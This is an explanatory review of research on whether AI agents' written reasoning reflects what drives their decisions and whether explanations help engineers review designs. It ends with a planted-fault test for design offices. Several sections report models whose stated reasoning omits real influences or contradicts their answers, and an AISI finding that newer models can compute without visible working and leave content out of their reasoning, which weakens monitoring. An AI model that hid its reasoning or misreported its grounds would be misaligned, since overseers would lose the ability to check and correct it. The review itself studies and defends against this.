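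| Task | Average, before | Average, before and after | Qwen3-235B, before | Qwen3-235B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 46% | 83% | 70% |
| Judging claims | 70% | 46% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements against tables | 29% | 22% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 23% | 74% | 16% |

Qwen3-235B's result on the programs shows why agreement between an explanation and an answer is weak evidence that the explanation drove the answer. The model's predicted output matched its own record of the variables in 74% of cases, so a reader who compared the two would usually have concluded that the record explained the answer. Only 16% of cases also passed after the edit. The model could work out the output directly from the program, so it didn't need the record. An agent that chooses materials may also reach its answer without its table, because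 it has read about many hot titanium brackets.

Ignoring a false edit can be reasonable, and the standard instructions did not warn the models that someone might change their work. But the models were also less likely to follow an edit that corrected a mistake than one that introduced a mistake. A design reviewer needs the opposite, since reviewers usually edit an agent's table to correct it.

Stronger instructions helped little. When Somov and colleagues told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, its before-and-after score rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% on claims. Requiring the model to pass the structure to a program, which applied the fixed rule as the last step, helped more. In most combinations of model and task, this shrank the gap between the two scores to less than 3 percentage points.

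This improvement is partly built in, as it is when a program adds up the totals in a QOC table, because the model can depart from its structure only by passing on different values. The experiment tested only open models from 2024 and 2025, with the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode switched off, so it cannot show how well the newest agents follow edits without such a tool.

### Reasoning with a planted error

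Models with a reasoning mode do not always follow their own written reasoning either. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible reasoning with a subtle flaw that led to a particular wrong answer. Each model first solved the problem normally. The researchers then placed the flawed reasoning at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue.

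The first condition is that the run is consistent. Its reasoning, explanation and answer must all support the same conclusion, or the text must openly explain why the conclusion changed. The second condition is that the planted reasoning has an influence, which means that it changes the conclusion of either the model's later reasoning or its answer.

faithful = 1 if both runs are consistent and the planted reasoning has an influence, otherwise 0

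They counted only cases where the planted reasoning contradicted the model's original conclusion, since otherwise nobody could tell whether it had any influence.

By this measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B was faithful in 73% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 27.5%. Faithfulness was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal questions (70%). In most failures, the text from the run with the planted error supported one answer and the model gave another.

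Han and colleagues call it a silent correction when a model's stated reasoning contains an error but its final answer is right. For example, a design report might wrongly use aluminium's room-temperature strength in a calculation, yet correctly recommend titanium. An engineer who copied that strength into the next project would repeat the error.

The definition is too strict in one respect, because it penalises behaviour that engineers would want from an agent. If a model openly points out the planted error and returns to its first answer, the planted text has changed neither conclusion, so the formula scores the model as unfaithful. Han and colleagues found that lack of influence caused fewer failures than inconsistency did, so this objection affects only part of the 49.7%.

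More accurate models were not reliably more faithful. After the researchers controlled for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, which was not statistically significant. An agent's record of good designs therefore gives little reason to believe that its stated reasons drove its decisions.

### Poker players that break their own rule

A stated reason can fail to drive an agent's action either because the agent concludes one thing and does another, or because its conclusion does not follow from its reasons. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured both failures in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker, where an agent repeatedly has to fold, call or raise.

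The agents almost always acted on their conclusions. When they wrote their decision on a separate line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

To test the earlier step, Wang had the agents write out four things before acting: their equity (roughly, their chance of winning the hand), the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call. The rule, which the instructions supplied, was:

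- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds
- otherwise call

In one poker hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Its own rule required it to raise, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

Haiku's decisions differed from those of a reference program 731 times, and in 653 of these errors all four lines were readable. Haiku had broken its stated rule in 218 of the 653 (33%). In another 38% it had badly misestimated the equity, and the remaining 29% were close calls. In all but one of the 218 violations, Haiku's decision was more cautious than the rule required. Broken rules made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's readable errors.

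The 218 violations are 11% of all Haiku's readable decisions. The true rate may be higher, because Wang looked for broken rules only among decisions that differed from the reference program's, and an agent can break its rule and still choose the same action as the program. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced violations from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

It's debatable which of Haiku's reasons was unfaithful. The remark about marginal strength may well have been the real reason for the decision, in which case the stated rule was unfaithful. A materials agent could similarly state that it picks the lightest bar that passes, list titanium at 20 grams and steel at 26, and then choose steel because it is "proven". Caution may be good engineering, but the agent should then list it among its criteria. Ordinary software can detect this kind of mismatch by applying the stated rule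 to the stated numbers, without access to the model.

### Influences that the agent does not mention

An agent's reasons can also follow logically from one another and still leave out what drove the decision. In *Lie to Me*, Young gave twelve open models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

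A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. If design agents behave similarly, the justification in a report will often omit influences that appear in the trace. A firm that receives only a summary of the trace may never learn about them.

Where the agent finds the cue also matters. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, planted signs of a user's preferences on questions such as politics and ethics. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, for example as a set of emails. Some stated the preference directly, and others left the model to infer it. The researchers then measured how often a model adopted the preference without recording that decision in its reasoning:

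silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision to follow it)

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those state the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool result than from a user message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between tool results and user messages ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

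This result is a concern for design agents because they get much of their information through tools, although preferences probably influence answers about ethics more than stress calculations. It also suggests that the customer-name test would be better if the tester put the name where the agent would normally find it, such as in an old email in the project files, rather than in the instructions.

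### How the measuring method changes the result

Researchers have to decide what counts as acknowledging an influence, and their decision can change the result considerably. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, all from cases where a model had switched to a hinted answer:

| Method | Traces classed as faithful |
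|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models for the traces without a match | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge | 69.7% |

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that its own careful analysis also led to B. The keyword search counts this trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and tended to reject such traces because they present the analysis as independent. For hints based on someone's opinion, the search with the panel classed 97.3% of traces as faithful, while Sonnet classed 53.9% as faithful. The search and panel accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted two that they rejected.

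The model changed its answer after seeing the hint in these cases, so its claim of independent analysis is doubtful and Sonnet's reading fits the evidence better. But even a bare mention of the hint has some value in a design review. If an agent writes that the chief engineer favours titanium and that its own comparison agrees, the reviewer at least knows to check the comparison.

The method also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve with the search and panel, but seventh with Sonnet. A supplier's claim that its agent is "95% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier says how it measured faithfulness.

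The difference was even larger in the poker study. Wang first searched each agent's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" to find its conclusion. This made Haiku appear to act against its conclusion in 26.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% when Wang used the separate decision line. Agents often mention an option before rejecting it, and the search picked up the rejected one. In a design report, the same kind of search could count "steel would also work, but titanium is lighter" as a decision for steel. A fixed field for the decision avoids this error and takes almost no extra work.

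All these methods examine only what a model writes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside five small open models instead. They split each model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and identified the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after writing out its reasoning. They then removed these shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

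Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

The amount of overlap was a weak predictor of the size of this drop. Cases with above-average overlap were only about 8% more likely than the baseline to have an above-average drop. Some features that drove the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. Tests like this require access to a model's internal activity, which engineering firms don't have for commercial models.

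### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

One objection to these findings is that they apply the wrong standard. Young reports that Baker and colleagues distinguish the strict requirement that a reasoning trace mirror the model's internal computation from the weaker one that it correlate with safety-relevant behaviour. An engineer's notes also leave out many influences, but a colleague can still find a wrong unit in them. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "no strength data at 300 °C, so use the value at 20 °C" in the agent's trace has found a serious error, whether or not the trace also mentions the customer.

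The hints in these experiments are also very easy to follow. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation, and those steps then have to appear in the trace. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, supports this argument. It found that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

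The reply is convincing for problems that appear in a trace. It gives much less reason to trust a trace with no visible problems, because a model can omit something that influenced its decision and still write sound reasoning. A reviewer can use the trace to find errors but should not treat a lack of errors as approval.

The argument about long calculations is also getting weaker as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

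One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. An engineering student could probably size all three bars for the bracket in 40 minutes, so a current model may be able to size them without any visible calculation.

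Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Similarly, OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

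These tests cover mathematics and misbehaviour, not design decisions. They still give engineering firms another reason to have agents do calculations with tools, so that the action log records them, even when the model could do them unaided.

### Training for faithfulness

Ordinary training can make explanations less faithful. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same models at different stages of training. MiMo-7B was faithful in 60% of cases after training on worked examples, but in only 46% after further reinforcement learning. Olmo-3-7B fell from 61% to 51%. This kind of reinforcement learning mainly rewards correct answers in the right format, so it does not penalize a model when its reasoning and its answer disagree.

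Several groups have tried to train for faithfulness directly. Somov and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer responses that followed an edited structure over responses that ignored it. The Qwen model's before-and-after score on chemistry grading rose from 52% to 73%. On claims, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its consistency before the edit rose from 72% to 93%, but it responded no better to corrections, with its before-and-after score slipping from 31% to 29%.

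Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, trained models to depend more on each step of their reasoning. They replaced one step at a time with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measured how much less likely the original answer became:

score = log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | altered reasoning)

A score of s means the alteration made the answer eˢ times less likely. The models were then trained on examples where the alteration had disrupted the answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.58 to 1.33 after training, so a typical altered step made the answer 3.8 times less likely, up from 1.8 times.

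Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on the same problems was 41%, compared with 50% for a version trained only for accuracy, and the error margins do not overlap. The aim also has a drawback for design work, because a model that depends heavily on every step will carry a wrong step through to its conclusion. Engineers would prefer an agent that notices the mistake and says so.

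Hase and Potts reward explanations that help a predictor guess how the model would answer a changed version of the question. In the main version of their method, they add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and run the model with and without it. The predictor reads the reasoning from the run with the cue and guesses the model's answer from the run without it. If the guess is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state more accurately whether the cue influenced its answer. Training then favours reasoning that led to a correct guess and discourages reasoning that did not.

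For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the share of influenced answers that the predictor could detect from 12% to 87% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with false alarms below 3%. Because the training targets the report of the influence and not the influence itself, an agent trained this way might still favour titanium for the rocket company. But it would be more likely to report that influence, and the reviewer could then object.

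The gains were much smaller for more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different object or reversing what it asks for. The predictor's accuracy improved by about 2 percentage points, and on two of the four sets of questions it improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its explanations had improved. These general changes are closer to the questions a design reviewer would ask, such as what the agent would choose if the bracket were longer.

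The method also helped little with evidence against an answer. Hase and Potts scored Qwen3-235B by combining the detection rate with the rate of avoiding false alarms. Training raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Much of the case for the titanium bracket is evidence against the other metals, since heat weakens the aluminium and the steel bar is heavier. If the result carries over to design, this kind of training would help least with an agent's explanation of why it rejected the alternatives.

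## Usefulness: whether explanations improve engineers' decisions

An agent could report truthfully why it rejected aluminium and steel, and an engineer reading the report could still fail to notice that the engine vibrates. The report would be faithful because it matches the agent's reasons for its decision, but its usefulness depends on what the engineer does with it, so measuring usefulness takes an experiment with readers.

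An explanation is useful if readers do a task better with it than without it. For a design reviewer, the main tasks are catching a bad choice, accepting a good one quickly, and revising a design that needs work. The same text can help with one task and hinder another. For example, a long list of assumptions might help a reviewer catch a wrong load but also prompt needless questions about a sound design.

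### Satisfaction, trust and persuasion

Asking readers to rate an explanation is much easier than testing how it affects their decisions, but ratings can overstate or understate its usefulness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Martens and colleagues, in which a language model turned technical explanations of predictions into stories. Readers found the stories more convincing in at least 90% of cases, and for one type of explanation they also understood the predicting model much better, but their agreement with its decisions did not change. In a lending experiment, Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) found that people undervalued explanations that made their decisions more accurate. An office that lets its engineers vote on a report format could therefore drop the format that helps them most.

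*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what someone does with advice. An engineer can distrust a tool and still have to use it. Persuasion is different from both. An explanation persuades if it makes readers agree with the agent more often, which improves their decisions only when the agent is right.

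High quality ratings don't establish that an explanation improves decisions either. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a kind that had scored over 4 out of 5 for quality in earlier work. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, read them and judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was. They were right in 41.7% of cases with the data alone and in 39.2% when they also had the explanation, a difference well within chance. The result is a reason for caution about quality scores, but it doesn't measure how explanations affect people's decisions.

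### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review ask people for a first judgement, show them the advice, and let them change their minds. Two ratios then summarise the result:

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements that met right advice

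relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept despite wrong advice / all right first judgements that met wrong advice

Suppose an engineer reviews 100 designs, 20 of which have a fault. The agent says that every one of them meets its requirements. The engineer judges each design alone, then reads the agent's statement and decides. All the numbers are invented:

| Design | Engineer's first judgement | Number of designs | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
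|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Sound | Faulty | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Faulty | Faulty | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Faulty | Sound | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 80 | 81 |

Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 12/24 (50%) to 18/24 (75%) and lowered relative self-reliance from 12/14 (86%) to 7/14 (50%). They led the engineer to accept more of the agent's correct recommendations, but also more of its incorrect ones.

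Overall accuracy hides this change because it rises from 80% to 81%. An engineer who accepted everything would also score 80%. If each missed fault costs €50,000 and each needless query costs €500, the five additional faulty designs cost €250,000 and the six avoided queries save €3,000.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses a related measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the invented table, it rises from 8 of 76 accepted designs (11%) to 13 of 87 (15%). In the paper's experiment, people accepted more answers when they saw reasoning traces or explanations. False trust was highest when explanations argued only for the answer and lowest when they gave reasons for and against it. This result supports asking a design agent for both the strengths and weaknesses of its choice.

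The two ratios leave out designs on which the engineer and the agent make the same mistake. With the beam's load, for example, the engineer could easily also assume that the machine stands still. An explanation would be most valuable if it prompted the engineer to question that assumption, but neither ratio would count this. A test of design explanations should therefore report these cases separately.

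### The jet-engine bracket experiments

The experiments in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice* (Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert, 2025) are the closest to design review. Each of the 90 participants chose the better of two jet-engine brackets 30 times. The brackets came from a set of 381 that engineers had submitted to a General Electric design challenge. Participants could rotate each bracket on screen, see how it deformed under load, and compare the two on a graph.

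In the first experiment, 33 participants weighed mass against deformation. In the second, 57 others also considered the time needed to print the bracket in metal. Participants needed at least one university course in mechanics, but only five of the 90 described themselves as working professionals, and nearly all the rest were students.

A simulated model suggested one bracket in each pair. To decide which was better, the researchers sorted the whole set of brackets into layers. The top layer held every bracket that no other bracket beat on all the criteria together. They removed that layer, found the next one, and so on. A bracket from a higher layer counted as better. Of the 30 suggestions, 15 were right and 6 were wrong. In the other 9 pairs, both brackets came from the same layer and the suggestion was arbitrary.

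About half of the people in the second experiment also saw an explanation, which consisted of another bracket that the model would have suggested, with its performance figures. The table gives the median participant's results:

| | Two criteria | Three criteria | Three criteria, with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| The same, after a right suggestion | 73% | 76% | 73% |
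| The same, after a wrong suggestion | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Followed suggestions that were right or wrong | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Followed arbitrary suggestions | 78% | 45% | 44% |

The example made no detectable difference to accuracy or reliance. The gap between 67% and 83% after wrong suggestions amounts to one choice for the median participant, because there were only six such pairs. Nandy and colleagues timed each choice and discarded those made in under half a second. They don't report how times with and without the example compared, so the experiment can't show whether explanations slow engineers down.

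They conclude that participants used the suggestions too little, because a participant who always chose correctly would have agreed with 71% of them (15 of 21). But people also disagree with right suggestions when they make mistakes of their own. Someone who ignored the suggestions completely and chose the better bracket 76% of the time would agree with

(15 × 0.76 + 6 × 0.24) / 21 = 61%

of them. The observed 62% in the second experiment is almost exactly that. Participants may not have distrusted the model so much as paid it no attention. Nobody made the choices without suggestions, and nobody gave a first judgement, so the data can't settle the question or yield the two reliance ratios.

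The arbitrary suggestions had a clearer effect. With two criteria, participants followed 78% of them, compared with about 50% expected if the suggestions had no influence. These pairs of brackets resemble many real design choices, in which one option is lighter and the other stiffer. The effect disappeared with three criteria, but the additional criterion may not be the reason, because the two experiments took place more than two years apart, with different people and different pairs of brackets.

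The experiment counted some disagreements about priorities as errors. The sorting weighted all criteria equally, but some participants put strength first because the bracket was for an aircraft. An explanation that stated the weights would have exposed this disagreement, but the example did not. One participant saw "little correlation" between the examples and the part. When the researchers asked whether the examples had helped, 15 people said yes and 14 said no. The result is therefore good evidence against this kind of example, but little evidence about justifications that give a load, a temperature and a rejected alternative.

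In *Con-Struct*, Vyas, Cheruku and Krishnamurthy (2025) studied design revision with 24 people who designed simple trusses. Half worked with an agent that asked questions, such as why a new joint at the centre had reduced the deformation. Their designs performed no better than those of the group without an agent. But they made fewer changes per minute, which the researchers interpreted as more deliberate work, and reported spending less mental effort on things unrelated to the problem. Participants using the agent had to supply the reasons themselves, so they kept the benefit of thinking the argument through.

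### Written reasons that increase agreement

A choice of which concepts to develop further is harder to check than a choice between two finished brackets. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied this kind of choice by having 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to an innovation challenge, which produced 3,002 decisions. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some worked alone, some received a language model's recommendation, and others received the recommendation with written reasons.

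Evaluators who saw the model's recommendation, with or without written reasons, did better than those who worked alone. Adding reasons made evaluators agree with the model more, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions. They agreed more when the text was more persuasive and more consistent across the criteria. *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a news item from APH Networks, reports that evaluators were more inclined to defer to a wrong recommendation when it came with reasons.

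"Wrong" here means that independent human experts disagreed with the model, not that a rejected idea was built and succeeded. Lane and colleagues are also cautious about their most worrying result, that written reasons may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. If this effect carries over to engineering, it would be hard to notice. Later calculations or tests will probably catch a bad concept that survives screening, but they are never run on a good concept that an agent has persuaded engineers to reject.

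An engineer often has information that the agent lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment on this situation with 752 people recruited online. They played hiring managers and predicted whether each of 40 job candidates would be hired, with a small payment for each right answer. For the first 20, both the participants and the model had the candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, the participants also had a personality rating, which mattered more than education or experience, and they knew that the model did not have it. They made each prediction once before seeing the model's recommendation and once after.

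| In the second half | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy over the first half (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People who saw the reasoning made less use of what only they knew. The size of the effect is uncertain because the reasoning had already slightly improved accuracy in the first half, leaving less room for improvement in the second. This limitation doesn't apply to the rise in agreement. Shortening the text made no clear difference, so an office can't count on shorter justifications to avoid the effect.

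Engineers could behave the same way with the beam's load. An agent that has only the data sheet might correctly derive 2 kilonewtons from the machine's weight, and an engineer who has heard the machine rattle might read the derivation and accept the figure without mentioning the rattle. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment knew exactly which fact the model lacked, whereas a design engineer usually has to work that out.

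How confident an explanation sounds also affects whether people accept the answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a model's answers to simple factual questions, each with a sound or flawed rationale. One flawed rationale placed Miami in California, although the answer correctly said that the city is not on the American West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one. Adding one sentence about confidence had a slightly larger effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the model said it was certain and 84% when it said it was unsure. In a design report, a phrase such as "fairly high confidence" could therefore influence the reviewer more than the evidence next to it, unless the agent has to explain the basis for its confidence.

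Sun and colleagues found no effect of showing the rationale at once, after a delay or only on request. They had only 22 or 23 people per format, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also measured whether people accepted the answers, not whether people made better decisions. A person who rejects a correct answer because its rationale is flawed has an understandable reason but still misjudges the answer.

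### Explanations that improved performance

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found that explanations clearly improved workers' performance at a Siemens factory. The workers inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects such as missing components. All of them saw a score from an image-recognition model, and half also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the places that had most influenced the score. The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

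Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the faulty items that a person catches and the sound items that the person passes.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faulty products or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
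| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With the heatmap, the factory workers followed more of the model's right predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, without slowing down from about five seconds per picture. Workers without the heatmap did worse than the model they were supposed to check, which scored 95.6% alone, while the average worker with the heatmap did slightly better than the model. The radiologists didn't slow down with heatmaps either, but they improved by following right predictions more often. They overruled slightly fewer of the wrong ones and didn't find more lesions.

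### Why the experiments disagree

The tasks differ in how soon a reader can find out the truth. A reader can check right away whether a component is on the circuit board, but whether a new idea is promising may stay unclear for years. Most design decisions fall between these two.

Expertise only partly explains when explanations help. The factory workers knew their products well and benefited, but the radiologists, who are also experts, overruled fewer wrong predictions. Some of Lane and colleagues' evaluators were experts too. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or online workers, so the field has little evidence about professionals. The methods tested for improving reliance, which include explanations, had a positive effect in seven experiments, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

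How easily the reader can check the explanation fits the pattern better:

| Experiment | Explanation | How a reader could check it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nandy and colleagues | A similar bracket | There was no stated reason to check | None found |
| Lane and colleagues | Written reasons about an idea's merits | Mostly by forming a separate opinion | More agreement, no better decisions |
| Chen and colleagues | Reasoning from education and experience | Against past cases, but the missing factor wasn't in the text | More agreement, less use of own knowledge |
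| Senoner and colleagues, factory | A marked spot on the product | By looking at the spot and at a picture of a good product | Better with right and wrong predictions |
| Senoner and colleagues, X-rays | A marked region of the lung | By looking, though shadows are ambiguous | Better with right predictions only |

This interpretation draws on very different experiments, none of which varied checkability alone. Heatmaps also differ from prose in other ways, such as having no tone of voice. But it is a sensible expectation for design. A reviewer can check "97 megapascals at 300 °C, against a limit of 400" much as the factory worker checks a marked spot. "Well suited to demanding environments" is closer to the reasons the evaluators read. A justification for the beam's load, however easy to check, shares the weakness of the hiring experiment because it leaves out the vibration.

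### Interfaces for checking an agent's work

The explanations in these experiments were short, but a design agent's record can run to hundreds of steps, and few people read such records in full. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention interviews with seventeen software developers who described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, looked for a better way to present such records. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and a person can inspect the plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. In the first of three twelve-person studies, participants used the agent for tasks such as comparing the prices of an annual aquarium pass and day tickets. Ten of the twelve attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In another task,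 a participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket held two.

The researchers then tried three summaries of a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, which was also the summary they liked least. They found the most with a summary organised around the specification (what the task required). When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed "reasonable".

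In the last study, a new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured its effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Time to find an error | −0.65 (faster) |
| Accuracy | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when the participant missed an error | 0.85 (higher) |

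Participants worked faster and were more confident when they were wrong, but the study detected no improvement in accuracy. With twelve participants, all three estimates are rough, and the study could have missed a real gain in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence still deserves attention because good design justifications also list requirements and assumptions. If a list omits an assumption, its tidy layout may still convince the reader that it is complete. The researchers suggest also showing what the agent looked for and did not find, and which sources it never opened. For the aluminium bracket, the reviewer would then see the failed database queries for steel.

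### Judging explanations by the actions they enable

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should evaluate a model's explanations by whether they help people decide and act well. They doubt that current tests of faithfulness work on language models, partly because a model can react to a change as small as a missing comma. They would rather treat an explanation as an argument for a person to examine than as a report of what happened inside the model, and they want it to make its assumptions and uncertainties clear.

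They don't propose to abandon faithfulness, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." That is too strong for design, because an engineer can safely act on any reason that an independent check, such as a solver result, confirms.

Herrewijnen and colleagues present an argument but no experiment. They suggest testing it by measuring decisions directly, comparing accuracy, time, workload and harmful overrides with and without explanations.

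### A planted-fault test for a design office

An office can run such a test with planted errors, which the DUCTILE researchers suggested for keeping engineers alert, by comparing how many its engineers find with and without explanations. A test could work as follows:

1. Choose 20 past design tasks with known good solutions, and collect the requirements, data and tools for each.
2. Plant a fault in the inputs to ten of them. For the bracket, the tester could replace the high-temperature strength curve with an ordinary data sheet, or remove the note about vibration from the agent's copy of the brief but not from the engineer's.
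3. Let the agent design and justify all 20 parts as usual. A tester who edits the finished design instead will leave an explanation that contradicts it, which makes the fault too easy to find. Check that each planted fault has survived into the design and that the other ten designs are sound.
4. Give each engineer the requirements, the design files and the action log, and ask for a first judgement.
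5. Show the agent's statement that the design meets its requirements, with or without the justification, and ask for a final decision, the reasons for it and a proposed correction.

One group of engineers should review half of the bracket designs with a justification and the other half without. A second group should review the same designs with the halves swapped. Differences between engineers and between designs then largely cancel out, and no engineer sees the same design twice.

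If the office can spare the people, a third condition should use placebo text, a description of the part that is as long as the justification but gives no reasons. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, such text raised the model readers' confidence about as much as real explanations did. If engineers do equally well with the placebo, the reasons aren't helping. The office could also compare prose with a structured record, but each added condition leaves fewer decisions per condition.

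The two reliance ratios require a first judgement, but it also makes people think before they see the agent's view, which they may not do on an ordinary working day. The office could skip the first judgement for some designs to see how much it changes the results.

The main outcome should be the share of faults that engineers identify. An engineer who rejects the bracket because titanium seems expensive hasn't identified the wrong yield strength. The office should also record false alarms on sound designs, the time per review, engineers' confidence in designs whose faults they missed, and whether their proposed corrections would work. It should decide how to score these measures before anyone sees the results.

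Sample size is the hardest part. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions on faulty designs in each condition has to be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults found without and with the justification. If the justification raises the share from 50% to 70%, n is about 90. Each engineer reviews five faulty designs in each condition, so the office needs 18 engineers. At half an hour per design, that is 180 hours of work. If the share rises only to 60%, n is about 384, and the office needs 77 engineers. A team of eight could reliably detect only an improvement of nearly 30 percentage points.

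The formula treats every decision as independent, which is optimistic. If the justification mentions the planted fault, almost every engineer will find it, and ten faults are a small sample of the mistakes an agent can make. Varying the faults is therefore as important as adding engineers. A small office could spread the planted faults over a year of ordinary reviews.

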